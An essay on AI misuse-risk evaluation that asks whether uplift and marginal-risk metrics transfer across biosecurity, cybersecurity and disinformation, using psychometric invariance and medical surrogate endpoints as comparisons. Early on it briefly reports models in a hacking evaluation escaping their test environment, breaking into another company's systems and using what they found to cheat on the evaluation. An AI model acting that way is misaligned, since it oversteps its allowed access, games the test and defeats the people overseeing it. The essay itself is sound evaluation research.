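# Whether threat-assessment metrics transfer across biosecurity, cybersecurity and disinformation, and what calibration they would need

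## Threat-assessment metrics and the three domains

A threat-assessment metric is a number or rating meant to show how much a tool, a model or a person raises the risk of deliberate harm. AI developers and government institutes use such metrics when they decide how freely to release a new model and what safeguards to add. The misuses they worry about include biological attacks (biosecurity), attacks on computer systems (cybersecurity) and the deliberate spread of falsehoods (disinformation). Testers usually measure each with separate tasks and scales. Researchers have begun to ask whether one metric could serve all three.

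The same rise in test scores can mean very different changes in danger across the three domains, because the danger depends on how the harm comes about, which the scores don't measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model raises novices' scores on a biology test, a hacking test and a propaganda-writing test from 20% to 40%. If a biological plot works only when the plotter gets ten such answers right in a row, the chance of success rises about a thousandfold, from about one in ten million to about one in ten thousand. A hacker who needs a single success and can make twenty independent attempts already had a 99% chance of getting in without the model, so it adds very little. A propagandist who has good copy but no readers gains nothing from better copy.

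Uplift is the usual term for the gain in someone's ability to do a harmful task with an AI model, compared with the tools already available. To measure it, researchers give one group a web browser and another group the browser plus the model, and set both the same task. If the first group completes three steps of a laboratory procedure on average and the second completes six, the uplift is three steps. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In the weapons-related studies that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares, results range from no significant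 effect to novices answering 4.16 times as accurately.

Marginal risk, a broader idea than uplift, is the risk a technology adds beyond what existed without it, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. A model that teaches a beginner to write convincing fake news in Portuguese gives that beginner a lot of uplift, but if the only people likely to run such a campaign already employ Portuguese writers, the marginal risk may be close to zero. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, gives several reasons why uplift and marginal risk can differ. Causing harm often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Attackers may already have tools that suit them better. Controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model's capabilities do.

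*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 guide for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular actor could cause a particular harm, and its height represents difficulty, not the severity of the harm. The ladder is the money, skill, materials and contacts the actor already has. AI adds rungs unevenly. It can supply propaganda without an audience, or an experimental design without the materials to carry it out. In cybersecurity, it can supply most of the ladder because the whole operation happens on computers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

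### Safe tasks in place of dangerous ones

The target task is the dangerous task whose result a tester wants to predict, such as growing a lethal virus or shutting down a hospital's computers. Testers can rarely run it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that imitating an attacker realistically may be too dangerous or unethical. Biology also poses a legal problem. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish their findings, risk unintentionally violating national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention.

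Evaluators therefore choose a proxy task, a safe task that replaces the dangerous one. Culturing harmless bacteria is a common example. Volunteers also have to stand in for the attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that nobody can recruit terrorists for a study, so evaluators have to guess which of a terrorist's traits matter and find volunteers who share them. AI company employees, the easiest participants for a developer to recruit, may be more technically sophisticated than many of the attackers they represent.

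Some proxy tasks are much closer than others to the misuse they stand in for. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's classification, the closest is an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system, which is essentially the criminal's own task done with permission. A less close proxy requires the same skills but removes the danger, such as making a safe biological agent with properties like those of a weapon. Other tests cover one difficult step or draw on roughly similar skills. Some are much easier than the misuse, so a model's failure is reassuring but its success proves little.

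The three domains differ in how directly they can be tested. Cybersecurity testers can sometimes work on the target task itself, which biologists can almost never do. Disinformation experimenters can show real persuasive text to real people, but they usually measure its effect by asking those people how far they agree with a statement before and after. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, outside the laboratory, getting content to people often costs more than producing it, and competing messages may weaken its effect.

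A proxy can mislead even when it looks close to the task it stands for. The same report describes an AI system that finished in the top 3% of the 2025 picoCTF, a high-school-level hacking contest, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional contest.

### Five differences between the domains

The domains also differ in what happens after an attack, which affects what a metric should measure and whether anyone can check it.

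| Feature | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Illness and death | Lost money, stolen data, disabled systems | Changed beliefs or behaviour, loss of trust |
| How often attacks occur | From under one to about four a year, depending on the definition | Thousands of complaints a day in one national database | Continually, with no agreed unit to count |
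| How soon anyone learns the outcome | Hours or days for symptoms, longer for the cause | Typically two weeks, months for espionage | Often never with confidence |
| How fast defenders can respond | Slowly; some viruses have no vaccine | Often within weeks, sometimes too late | Slowly, because habits have to change |
| Where the damage comes from | Mostly a rare, very large success | Many small losses and some large attacks | Small effects on many people |

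Deaths are at least a unit that everyone recognises. Cyber harm is largely financial, and much of the loss has little to do with hacking skill. Americans lost about $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, with fraud accounting for more than $17.7 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts investment scams alone at $8.6 billion and data breaches at $435 million. A hacking metric calibrated to the overall total would therefore mostly track fraud. In disinformation, researchers can measure shifts in belief in percentage points, but they disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends and manipulation begins, so they may not agree that a given shift is a harm at all.

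Biological attacks are so rare that the count depends heavily on the definition. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, and notes that the record includes hoaxes and threats. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 attacks from 1970 to 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* reports 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020.

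At rates like these, it is very hard to check a metric against events. Suppose AI doubled the true rate from one incident a year to two. Over five years, the expected count would rise from five to ten. But chance alone would produce ten or more incidents about 3% of the time at the old rate, and the count would reach ten only a little over half the time at the new one. The FBI's centre, which receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, would notice a doubling within the week, but it might not know why, since better detection and fuller reporting also raise counts. With influence campaigns, it is not even clear whether to count a post, an account, or a year of coordinated posting as one attack.

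A metric improves only when someone can compare its predictions with results, so it matters how long the results take to learn. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security consultancy Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), gives a median of 14 days between an intrusion and its discovery in 2025, and 122 days for cyber espionage. Biological agents usually produce symptoms within hours or days, though *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents* notes that these look like flu at first. Establishing that the outbreak was deliberate is harder. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's historical cases include a regional anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases that remained only a suspected act of biological warfare. In disinformation, an experimenter can see a change of mind immediately and check again two months later, but a lost election has too many causes to be checked this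 way.

One attempt to borrow rules from another field has already gone wrong because defences develop faster in some fields than in others. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Both the company and its critics drew on computer security's rules for disclosing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that those rules depend on how quickly software can be fixed, since a programmer can often write a patch in weeks and automatic updates then install it everywhere. For some viruses, every attempt to make a vaccine has failed. Social habits are also hard to change, because the weakness is often something useful, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. In one experiment cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warning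 labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that people identified correctly only from 10.7% to 21.6%.

Software no longer fits that picture neatly either. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers exploit it, on average, a week before a patch is released. Defenders are also faster. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still singles out biosecurity as a domain where defence is especially difficult, partly because of contagion.

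The last difference may matter most for the design of a metric. Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on earlier estimates that a biological or chemical terrorist attack with ten times the deaths is about a third as likely. Each tenfold increase in size therefore contributes about three times as many expected deaths, and most of the expected deaths come from catastrophes that have not happened yet. They offer their figures as rough guesses, and sparse data make the estimates for the largest attacks very uncertain. But if the pattern is even approximately right, the average gain across a group of volunteers is a poor measure of biological danger. One volunteer in a hundred who completes the whole task with the model's help matters more than a modest improvement in the other ninety-nine. The average is reasonable to report for fraud or mass persuasion, where losses accumulate over thousands of attempts.

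### Where the idea of a universal metric comes from

In an appendix to their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose a metric that crosses all three domains. They sketch a numerical index of how closely a proxy task resembles its target, with a weight for each feature on which experts compare the two. They write that these weights need separate calibration for each domain. Calibration here means setting a metric's weights, baseline, thresholds or probabilities using data from the domain where people will use it. Such data are scarce and expensive for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that research into universal similarity metrics that transfer across biosecurity, cybersecurity and disinformation would "reduce calibration overhead".

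They do not claim to have found such a metric, and elsewhere in the paper they lean against the idea, saying that the test scores that predict biological uplift may not be the ones that predict hacking uplift. The studies they collected would not settle the question. Of the nine public evaluations they list, eight concern biological, chemical or related weapons, one concerns hacking, and none concerns disinformation.

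The domains might share three things, which differ a good deal in how much they assume. The one that assumes the least is a list of questions. The CSIS list includes which harm is at issue, which actor is involved, which obstacle the model removes and which obstacles remain. Testers can apply the same questions to a hacking scenario and a virus scenario and get answers that have nothing in common.

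A shared unit of measurement also assumes that equal scores describe the same kind of gain in every domain. If they do not, a score of 2 in biosecurity is not comparable to a 2 in cybersecurity, even if testers in both domains calculate it by dividing performance with the model by performance without it.

The strongest version of transfer is a shared set of numerical weights and thresholds. A rule such as "a fivefold gain calls for extra safeguards" would then apply unchanged to biosecurity, cybersecurity and disinformation, which makes sense only if a fivefold gain is about equally alarming in all three.

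## What it means for a metric to transfer

A metric transfers if it keeps its meaning and accuracy when it is used in a different domain. Psychologists, who often give the same questionnaire to different groups, have a precise term for keeping the same meaning. They call it measurement invariance, which holds when equal scores stand for equal amounts of the thing measured in every group. For example, a 7 would mean the same thing for teenagers as for their parents.

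The usual model treats a score as a sum:

score = intercept + loading × true level + error

The true level is the quantity of interest, which nobody can observe directly. In a depression questionnaire it is how depressed the person is, and in a threat-assessment metric it is the danger that an AI model adds. The loading is the number of points the score gains when the true level rises by one unit. The intercept is the score when the true level is zero, which for a threat-assessment metric is the score of a model that adds no danger. The error is the part of the score due to chance. If the intercept and loading are the same in every group, the expected score depends only on the true level, not on the group.

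### Three levels of invariance

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey answers, describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before. Configural invariance means that the test has the same structure in every group, with the same questions reflecting the same underlying quantity. Researchers can then use the test in every group, but they can't yet compare the results. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which means that a one-unit rise in the true level adds the same number of points in every group. This lets researchers compare changes. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, which lets researchers compare levels and say that one group has more of something than another.

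A model could score 50 out of 100 on both a biology test and a hacking test, yet pose twice as much danger in biology as in hacking. Suppose each unit of danger adds 10 points on either test. A harmless model would score 10 on the biology test by luck, but 30 on the hacking test because many of the questions come from ordinary programming courses. The model's danger would then be 4 units in biology (10 + 10 × 4 = 50) and 2 in hacking (30 + 10 × 2 = 50). Evaluators could still compare progress, because a 10-point improvement would mean one more unit of danger on either test.

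Unequal loadings rule out even that. Suppose a harmless model scores 10 on both tests, but each unit of danger adds 10 points in hacking and only 5 in biology, perhaps because the biology test has few questions on the steps where real plotters fail. A score of 50 then means 4 units of danger in hacking and 8 in biology. A 20-point gain means 2 more units in hacking and 4 more in biology. Adding a constant to one score can't fix this, because the gap widens as scores rise.

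*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* reports a check of this kind on a test of how people perform when an AI advises them. The structure and loadings held up well in comparisons by gender, age, education, managerial status, frequency of AI use and occupation. The thresholds, which serve as intercepts when answers are scored right or wrong, held up in every comparison except occupation. Two people in different jobs with the same score may therefore differ in ability, and this could not have been detected from the scores alone.

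Those people had at least answered the same questions. A virus test and a hacking test share no questions, so on the literal definition they fail at the configural level. Evaluators could ask for something looser, such as the same components (planning, obtaining what is needed, carrying it out) contributing to the score in each domain, but they would still need something to link the two scales. With such a link, psychologists can tolerate a lot of mismatch. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites a simulation in which groups could be compared without bias even when up to 80% of the questions worked differently across them, with the remaining questions anchoring the comparison. It isn't obvious what could anchor a comparison between growing a virus and breaking into a network.

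Invariance is doubtful even when AI models all take the same test. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed specifically for AI, says invariance can't be assumed on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, because developers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that social bias scores based on the probability of a text aren't in the same units across languages, because language models split text into pieces called tokens, and the same content can produce very different numbers of tokens depending on the language.

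### Measuring well and predicting well

Evaluators also want a score to predict something, which even a good measure may not do well. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure, and predictive validity is how well its scores predict the outcome they stand for. External validity is how well a result holds for other people, settings and tasks.

A model's release date would probably have some predictive validity for hacking skill, since newer models tend to be better at it. It would have no construct validity, because a date doesn't measure skill, and it would mislead if a company released a small, cheap model. Biology tests often have the opposite weakness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices, each helped by one of two AI models, wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. The scores may be a fair measure of planning, but according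 to the report they don't measure laboratory skill or show whether the plans would work. The picoCTF result lacked external validity, because the AI system's success in a high-school hacking contest didn't carry over to a professional one.

Measurement invariance doesn't guarantee equal prediction either. *Values in Psychometrics* explains that it is inconsistent with another definition of a fair test, under which the same score predicts the same outcome in every group. The two definitions conflict because scores contain error. If most models in a domain are harmless, error probably raised the score of a model that gets a 5, and the best guess at its true level is below 5. If most models in a domain are dangerous, error more likely lowered the score, and the best guess is above 5. A 5 therefore predicts less danger in the first domain than in the second, even though the test works identically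 in both.

Cut-offs pose a similar problem. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) showed that even an invariant test generally produces different error rates at the same cut-off in groups whose true levels differ. *Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2023) later corrected and generalised the result.

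An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in both fields a score matches a model's true level half the time, and is one point too high or one point too low a quarter of the time each. Models at level 5 or above are dangerous, and an alarm goes off at a score of 5 or above. Of 100 models in hacking, 60 are at level 6 or higher, 20 are at level 5 and 20 are at level 4. The alarm catches 75 of the 80 dangerous models, or 94%. Of 100 models in biology, 20 are at level 5, 20 are at level 4 and 60 are lower. The alarm catches 15 of the 20 dangerous models, or 75%. It misses dangerous models four times as often in biology as in hacking, even though the threshold is the same and the scale is perfectly comparable.

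### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has the best-documented record of what happens when people move a predictive metric to a new setting. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood cholesterol, that a drug trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Researchers use surrogates because measuring the real outcome would take too long, cost too much or raise ethical problems. An uplift study closely parallels such a trial, with the AI model corresponding to the drug, the proxy task to blood cholesterol and the target task to survival.

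*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposes a strict test for using a marker in place of a clinical outcome. Once a researcher knows a patient's marker readings, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. The marker must also predict the outcome, and a treatment that changes the marker must change the average outcome. For a shared threat-assessment metric, the matching condition would be that once an evaluator knows the score, learning whether it came from biosecurity or cybersecurity does not improve the prediction of harm.

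In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) call Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. They ask instead for evidence that the marker predicts how individual patients fare and that, across many trials, treatments with larger effects on the marker also have larger effects on the outcome.

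A marker can pass the patient-level check and fail the trial-level one. Some women with breast cancer who take drugs before surgery have no invasive cancer left when the surgeon operates. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that these patients later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across 12 trials with almost 12,000 patients, a treatment's effect on this marker explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death. The marker helped predict which patients would do well, but it was a poor guide to which drugs would help them. One possible reason is that patients with milder disease do better on both measures whatever drug they take.

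Uplift studies could go wrong in the same way. Skilled volunteers may do well on both the proxy task and the target task, whichever AI model they use. An evaluator couldn't infer from that correlation whether a model that raises scores on the proxy also raises performance on the target. To find out, evaluators would need to test many models on both tasks, and they usually can't run the target task.

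Even in cancer research, where such data exist, the results are often poor. Manyara and colleagues cite a review that classed 52% of surrogates as having a low correlation (0.7 or less) between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy task and uplift on the target task. At that level, the proxy would leave about 94% of the variation in target uplift unexplained.

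The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles the problem by recording where each marker applies. Its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists each marker with the disease, the patients, the type of approval and the way the drug works. The agency warns companies not to assume that a marker suitable for one drug programme will suit another in a different clinical setting. Some markers apply widely. The table describes blood pressure, as a marker for hypertension treatments, as "mechanism agnostic", meaning that the FDA doesn't tie it to one way of lowering blood pressure. Others transfer only under certain conditions. The FDA accepts bone density as the main measure of an osteoporosis drug in men only after trials in postmenopausal women have established that the drug works against spinal fractures.

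The entry for vaccines against H5N1 bird flu is the closest to what biosecurity would need, because it concerns an outbreak that may not have happened yet. A company can use antibody levels to infer that its vaccine works if, for example, a trial of a seasonal flu vaccine made with the same technology has linked those levels to protection. The metric does transfer in this case, but between two flu vaccines, which are much more alike than hacking and virology.

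The drug torcetrapib shows that a respected marker can improve while patients do worse. Several drugs that lower LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, also reduce heart disease. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by 25% and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72%. But in a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, all taking a statin, the death rate was 58% higher among those who also took torcetrapib. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 0.4 percentage points for deaths and 1.2 for cardiovascular events, over a median of 550 days. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol tests don't measure, though the researchers could not establish what caused the deaths. Niacin, a vitamin, also improves cholesterol readings, but according to *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction*, adding it to statins reduced neither cardiovascular disease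 nor deaths.

A marker can also become less predictive within a single disease. In advanced colorectal cancer, one analysis found that a treatment's effect on the time before the cancer grew again explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. A later, larger analysis found 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better follow-up treatments weakened the link by helping patients live longer after their cancer grew again. A hacking metric could become less predictive in the same way if defenders got better at containing break-ins.

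### Four kinds of calibration

When a metric doesn't transfer as it stands, evaluators can sometimes fix it with data from the new domain. They may need to set four things.

| What evaluators set | The question it answers | The failure it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How much should each component count? | Configural or metric: components matter in one domain and not another, or have different loadings |
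| Baseline | What would the score be with no added danger? | Scalar: unequal intercepts |
| Thresholds | At what score should someone act? | Unequal error rates and costs, which can remain under full invariance |
| Probabilities | How likely is harm at this score? | Unequal prediction, whether or not measurement is invariant |

In the earlier example with unequal intercepts, a new baseline is enough. Subtracting 10 from the biology score and 30 from the hacking score leaves 40 and 20, which correctly shows twice the danger in biology. In the example with unequal loadings, subtracting 10 from both leaves 40 and 40, and the evaluator still has to rescale one of the tests. If the loadings differ from one component to the next, each component needs its own weight, but no set of weights can correct a test that leaves out the step that matters most.

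Setting a separate threshold for each field can hide these problems without solving them. Suppose a regulator wants to act at 4 units of danger. With unequal intercepts, it could set the threshold at 50 in biology and 70 in hacking. With unequal loadings, it could choose 30 in biology and 50 in hacking. Either pair would work at that level of danger but would not show how scores compare at other levels. The regulator may also want different thresholds even when the fields share the same scale, because missing a biological attack could do far more harm than missing a fraud.

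Setting probabilities means matching predictions to how often the harm really happens. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* states the usual correction, in which *p* is the predicted probability and the odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen:

log(actual odds) = α + β × log(odds implied by *p*)

Perfectly calibrated predictions give α = 0 and β = 1. If a metric predicts a 10% chance of harm but the true odds in a new domain are ten times lower, changing α lowers the prediction to about 1%. If the predictions are too extreme, β is less than 1. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, a predicted 10% becomes 25% and a predicted 90% becomes 75%. Neither correction changes the order of the predictions, so, as *Perioperative risk scores* warns, a model can distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones well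 and still give the wrong absolute risks.

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide for medical researchers, repeats the advice to measure how well a model predicts in a new setting before changing it. Measuring this requires a record of predictions and outcomes, which is much easier to build for cybercrime than for biological attacks.

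### The premises behind a shared metric

The case for using one calibrated metric in all three domains rests on seven premises.

1. **There is one quantity to measure.** The dangers from a virus, a hack and a false story have to be amounts of the same thing. A general capability factor, meaning a tendency for AI models that are good at one kind of task to be good at others, would support a common measure of ability but not of harm.
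2. **The tests have the same structure.** The same components have to contribute to the score in each domain.
3. **Equal gains in score mean equal gains in danger.** Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the uplift ratio, performance with the AI divided by performance without it, allows comparison across domains because it has no units. Division does cancel out unequal loadings, but only if the intercepts are zero. With a loading of 10, doubling the true level from 1 to 2 doubles the score from 10 to 20 if the intercept is 0. If the intercept is 20, the score rises only from 30 to 40.
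4. **Equal scores mean equal danger.** A model that adds no danger has to get the same score everywhere.
5. **The scores predict equally well.** Results on safe tasks have to carry over to dangerous ones, and from there to actual harm, in the same way in each domain.
6. **Equal danger calls for the same response.** Missed threats and false alarms have to cost about the same relative to each other in every domain.
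7. **Sharing saves more than it costs.** The money and time saved on separate calibration have to outweigh the harm from any errors that sharing introduces.

An evaluator who only wants to compare how fast danger is growing does not need equal intercepts, but a regulator who wants a single threshold for biosecurity, cybersecurity and disinformation needs all seven premises to be at least roughly true.

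## Frameworks that put the same questions to every domain

Asking the same questions in every domain requires almost none of those premises, because the answers can be in different units. Researchers and companies have built several shared procedures like this, and most borrow from computer security or medicine.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, started from threat modelling, the practice of working out who might attack a computer system and how. They wanted to know how much risk open models add beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines or older software. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. After releasing them, the developer can't take them back and by default can't see what people do with them.

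Their procedure has six steps. Spear-phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email tailored to its victim, serves as an example:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here it might be a low-skilled fraudster who has a model write the emails.
2. Describe the existing risk. How much damage do such emails already do?
3. Describe the existing defences, such as the filters in email services and operating systems.
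4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do AI-written emails get past those filters more often than emails written by people?
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps by using AI to detect fraud.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption might be that writing the email was the expensive part of the fraud.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven kinds of misuse: spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, faked intimate images of real people, and child sexual abuse material. For each, they chose one earlier analysis and judged whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. The exception, a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues of computer-generated child abuse images, estimated how common the images already were, reviewed the legal and technical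 defences, and showed that most of the images came from one family of open models.

The ratings for biosecurity, cybersecurity and disinformation, each based on one analysis from 2023, look like this:

| Step | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Full | Partial: malware in broad terms, no clear attackers | Full |
| Existing risk | Absent | Absent | Partial: examples, but not their effect on society |
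| Existing defences | Partial: nothing on controls over materials or DNA synthesisers | Partial: some examples, such as rewards for reporting flaws | Absent: nothing on how well they work |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Absent: no comparison with the internet | Absent: no comparison with the internet or closed models | Absent: cheaper writing, but nothing on the cost of distribution |
| Ease of defence | Absent | Partial | Partial |
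| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent | Absent | Full |

None of the three analyses offered adequate evidence on the fourth step, which matters most for a decision about release. The ratings are a little harsh, because Kapoor and colleagues didn't require the studies to compare open models with anything, so a study could lose marks for leaving out a question it wasn't designed to answer. They acknowledge this, and say that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed.

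The gaps explain some of the disagreements in the field. One researcher finds that an open model gives accurate information about pandemic viruses and concludes that it is dangerous. Another points out that the same information is on the internet and concludes that it isn't. They agree about what the model can do but reach different conclusions because only the second has considered the existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. Later evidence is more mixed, and some trials have found large gains for novices.

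For disinformation, Musser's 2023 analysis estimated how much a propagandist could save by having a model write the posts, but it left out the cost of distribution, meaning running the accounts and keeping the platforms from closing them. If writing accounts for $10,000 of a $100,000 campaign, a model that writes everything for free cuts the total cost by only 10%.

### Opposite verdicts from the same steps

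Kapoor and colleagues also carried out two short analyses of their own, one of them on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for security flaws. Attackers have long had tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. Defenders have the same tools and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

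The other concerned faked intimate images. Here too, abusers already had tools. People had used Photoshop for years, and users of a single Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models let people produce a version of the model tuned to one particular person, which others could then use without any expertise. There were already real victims. Many of the models run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody can withdraw them, and defenders can only try to stop the images from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

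The two cases looked alike through the second step because older tools existed in both, but they differed in the evidence of harm and the prospects for defence.

Both verdicts date from February 2024, and later evidence has weakened the one on hacking. That verdict rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's Astra model discovered unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack, and turned them into working attacks. In one, a user only had to open a web file for the model's code to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer.

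Astra is a closed model, so its abilities don't directly contradict a judgement about open ones. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by only six months to a year. If that gap holds for hacking, an open model with Astra's abilities would appear between about March and September 2027. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

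To its credit, the procedure had put those assumptions in writing in its sixth step, where a reader could check them. A more lasting weakness is that the procedure has no rule for turning the six answers into a rating of "low" or "considerable". The low rating for hacking rested partly on a lack of evidence of misuse, and a more cautious analyst could have called the risk unknown. A reader also can't tell from the two ratings whether faked images posed twice or twenty times the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection, or where a biological threat would fall between them.

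### From a single success to real misuse

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, deal with a narrower question, the likelihood that people will use an AI system for a particular harm. They sort the evidence into three stages, whose initials give the framework its name:

- Plausibility is whether the system can do the harmful thing at all, even once.
- Performance is how well it does it, including how reliably and cheaply, compared with the methods attackers already have.
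- Observed use is whether people misuse the system in this way in practice.

For propaganda, a tester playing the attacker might first try to get a model to write one convincing fake article. Experimenters could then compare the effect of the model's articles with that of real propaganda, and the company's investigators could look for accounts producing such articles. Goldstein and Sastry intend the stages to work for any kind of misuse, partly so that researchers in one domain can learn from methods in another.

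It is easy to show that a misuse is plausible but hard to rule it out, because a model that fails a task may succeed with a better prompt. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved performance. They suggest a safety margin, so that testers count a misuse as plausible if later fine-tuning could plausibly close the gap between what the model does and the dangerous task. The width of the margin is a matter of judgement, and there is no standard way to measure it.

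The stages are the same in every domain, but the available evidence differs. Cybersecurity researchers can collect evidence for all three stages. Disinformation researchers can find accounts that use AI, although this doesn't show that the accounts changed anyone's mind. In biosecurity, there is almost no evidence for the third stage because attacks are so rare. A finding of "no observed use" is therefore fairly reassuring about a common type of cyberattack but provides almost no information about biological weapons.

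Even where misuse is common, a lack of evidence can be hard to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Perhaps few people misused the model, or perhaps those who did hid it well. Goldstein and Sastry point out that investigators who study secret behaviour see only what someone failed to conceal.

### Saying who the attacker is

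Both procedures depend on who the attacker is, and evaluators often leave that vague. Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang draws from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. A developer would choose a profile before running a test, so that it could not respond to an alarming result by claiming it had meant a less capable attacker.

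Zhang wrote the taxonomy mainly for developers of open models, who can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. Such a mistake could be serious. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model.

A profile makes it much easier to compare two tests in the same domain. If one biology test assumes a well-funded group with a year and no scientific training, and another assumes a trained microbiologist with a month and little money, a reader can see why a model that explains basic laboratory methods looks more dangerous in the first. A profile is less useful for comparing tests across domains, because the same funding can remove the main obstacle in one domain but not in another. A group with $50,000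 can rent plenty of computing power for a hacking campaign, but it may struggle to equip a laboratory.

The taxonomy covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not disinformation. None of its six attributes covers whether an actor has an audience or is trusted by it. Without a seventh attribute for this, a propagandist with a million loyal followers and no technical skill would look like a minor threat.

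### Extending a reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is the most detailed of these procedures. Its checklist has questions about the threat, how the test was built and graded, the exact model version and safeguards, the results, the human comparison and the conclusions. The paper describes extending the standard to other domains as "relatively straightforward" and names cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better ones), but not disinformation.

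The claim mostly holds for cybersecurity. Readers of a hacking evaluation also need to know which version of the model the testers used, how they got the best performance out of it, how many times they ran the test and how well people did on it. Some items are easier in cybersecurity. For example, a computer can usually check whether an attack worked. Two biologists may disagree about whether a written answer on growing a virus is correct, so a report on a biology test should state how often the graders agreed.

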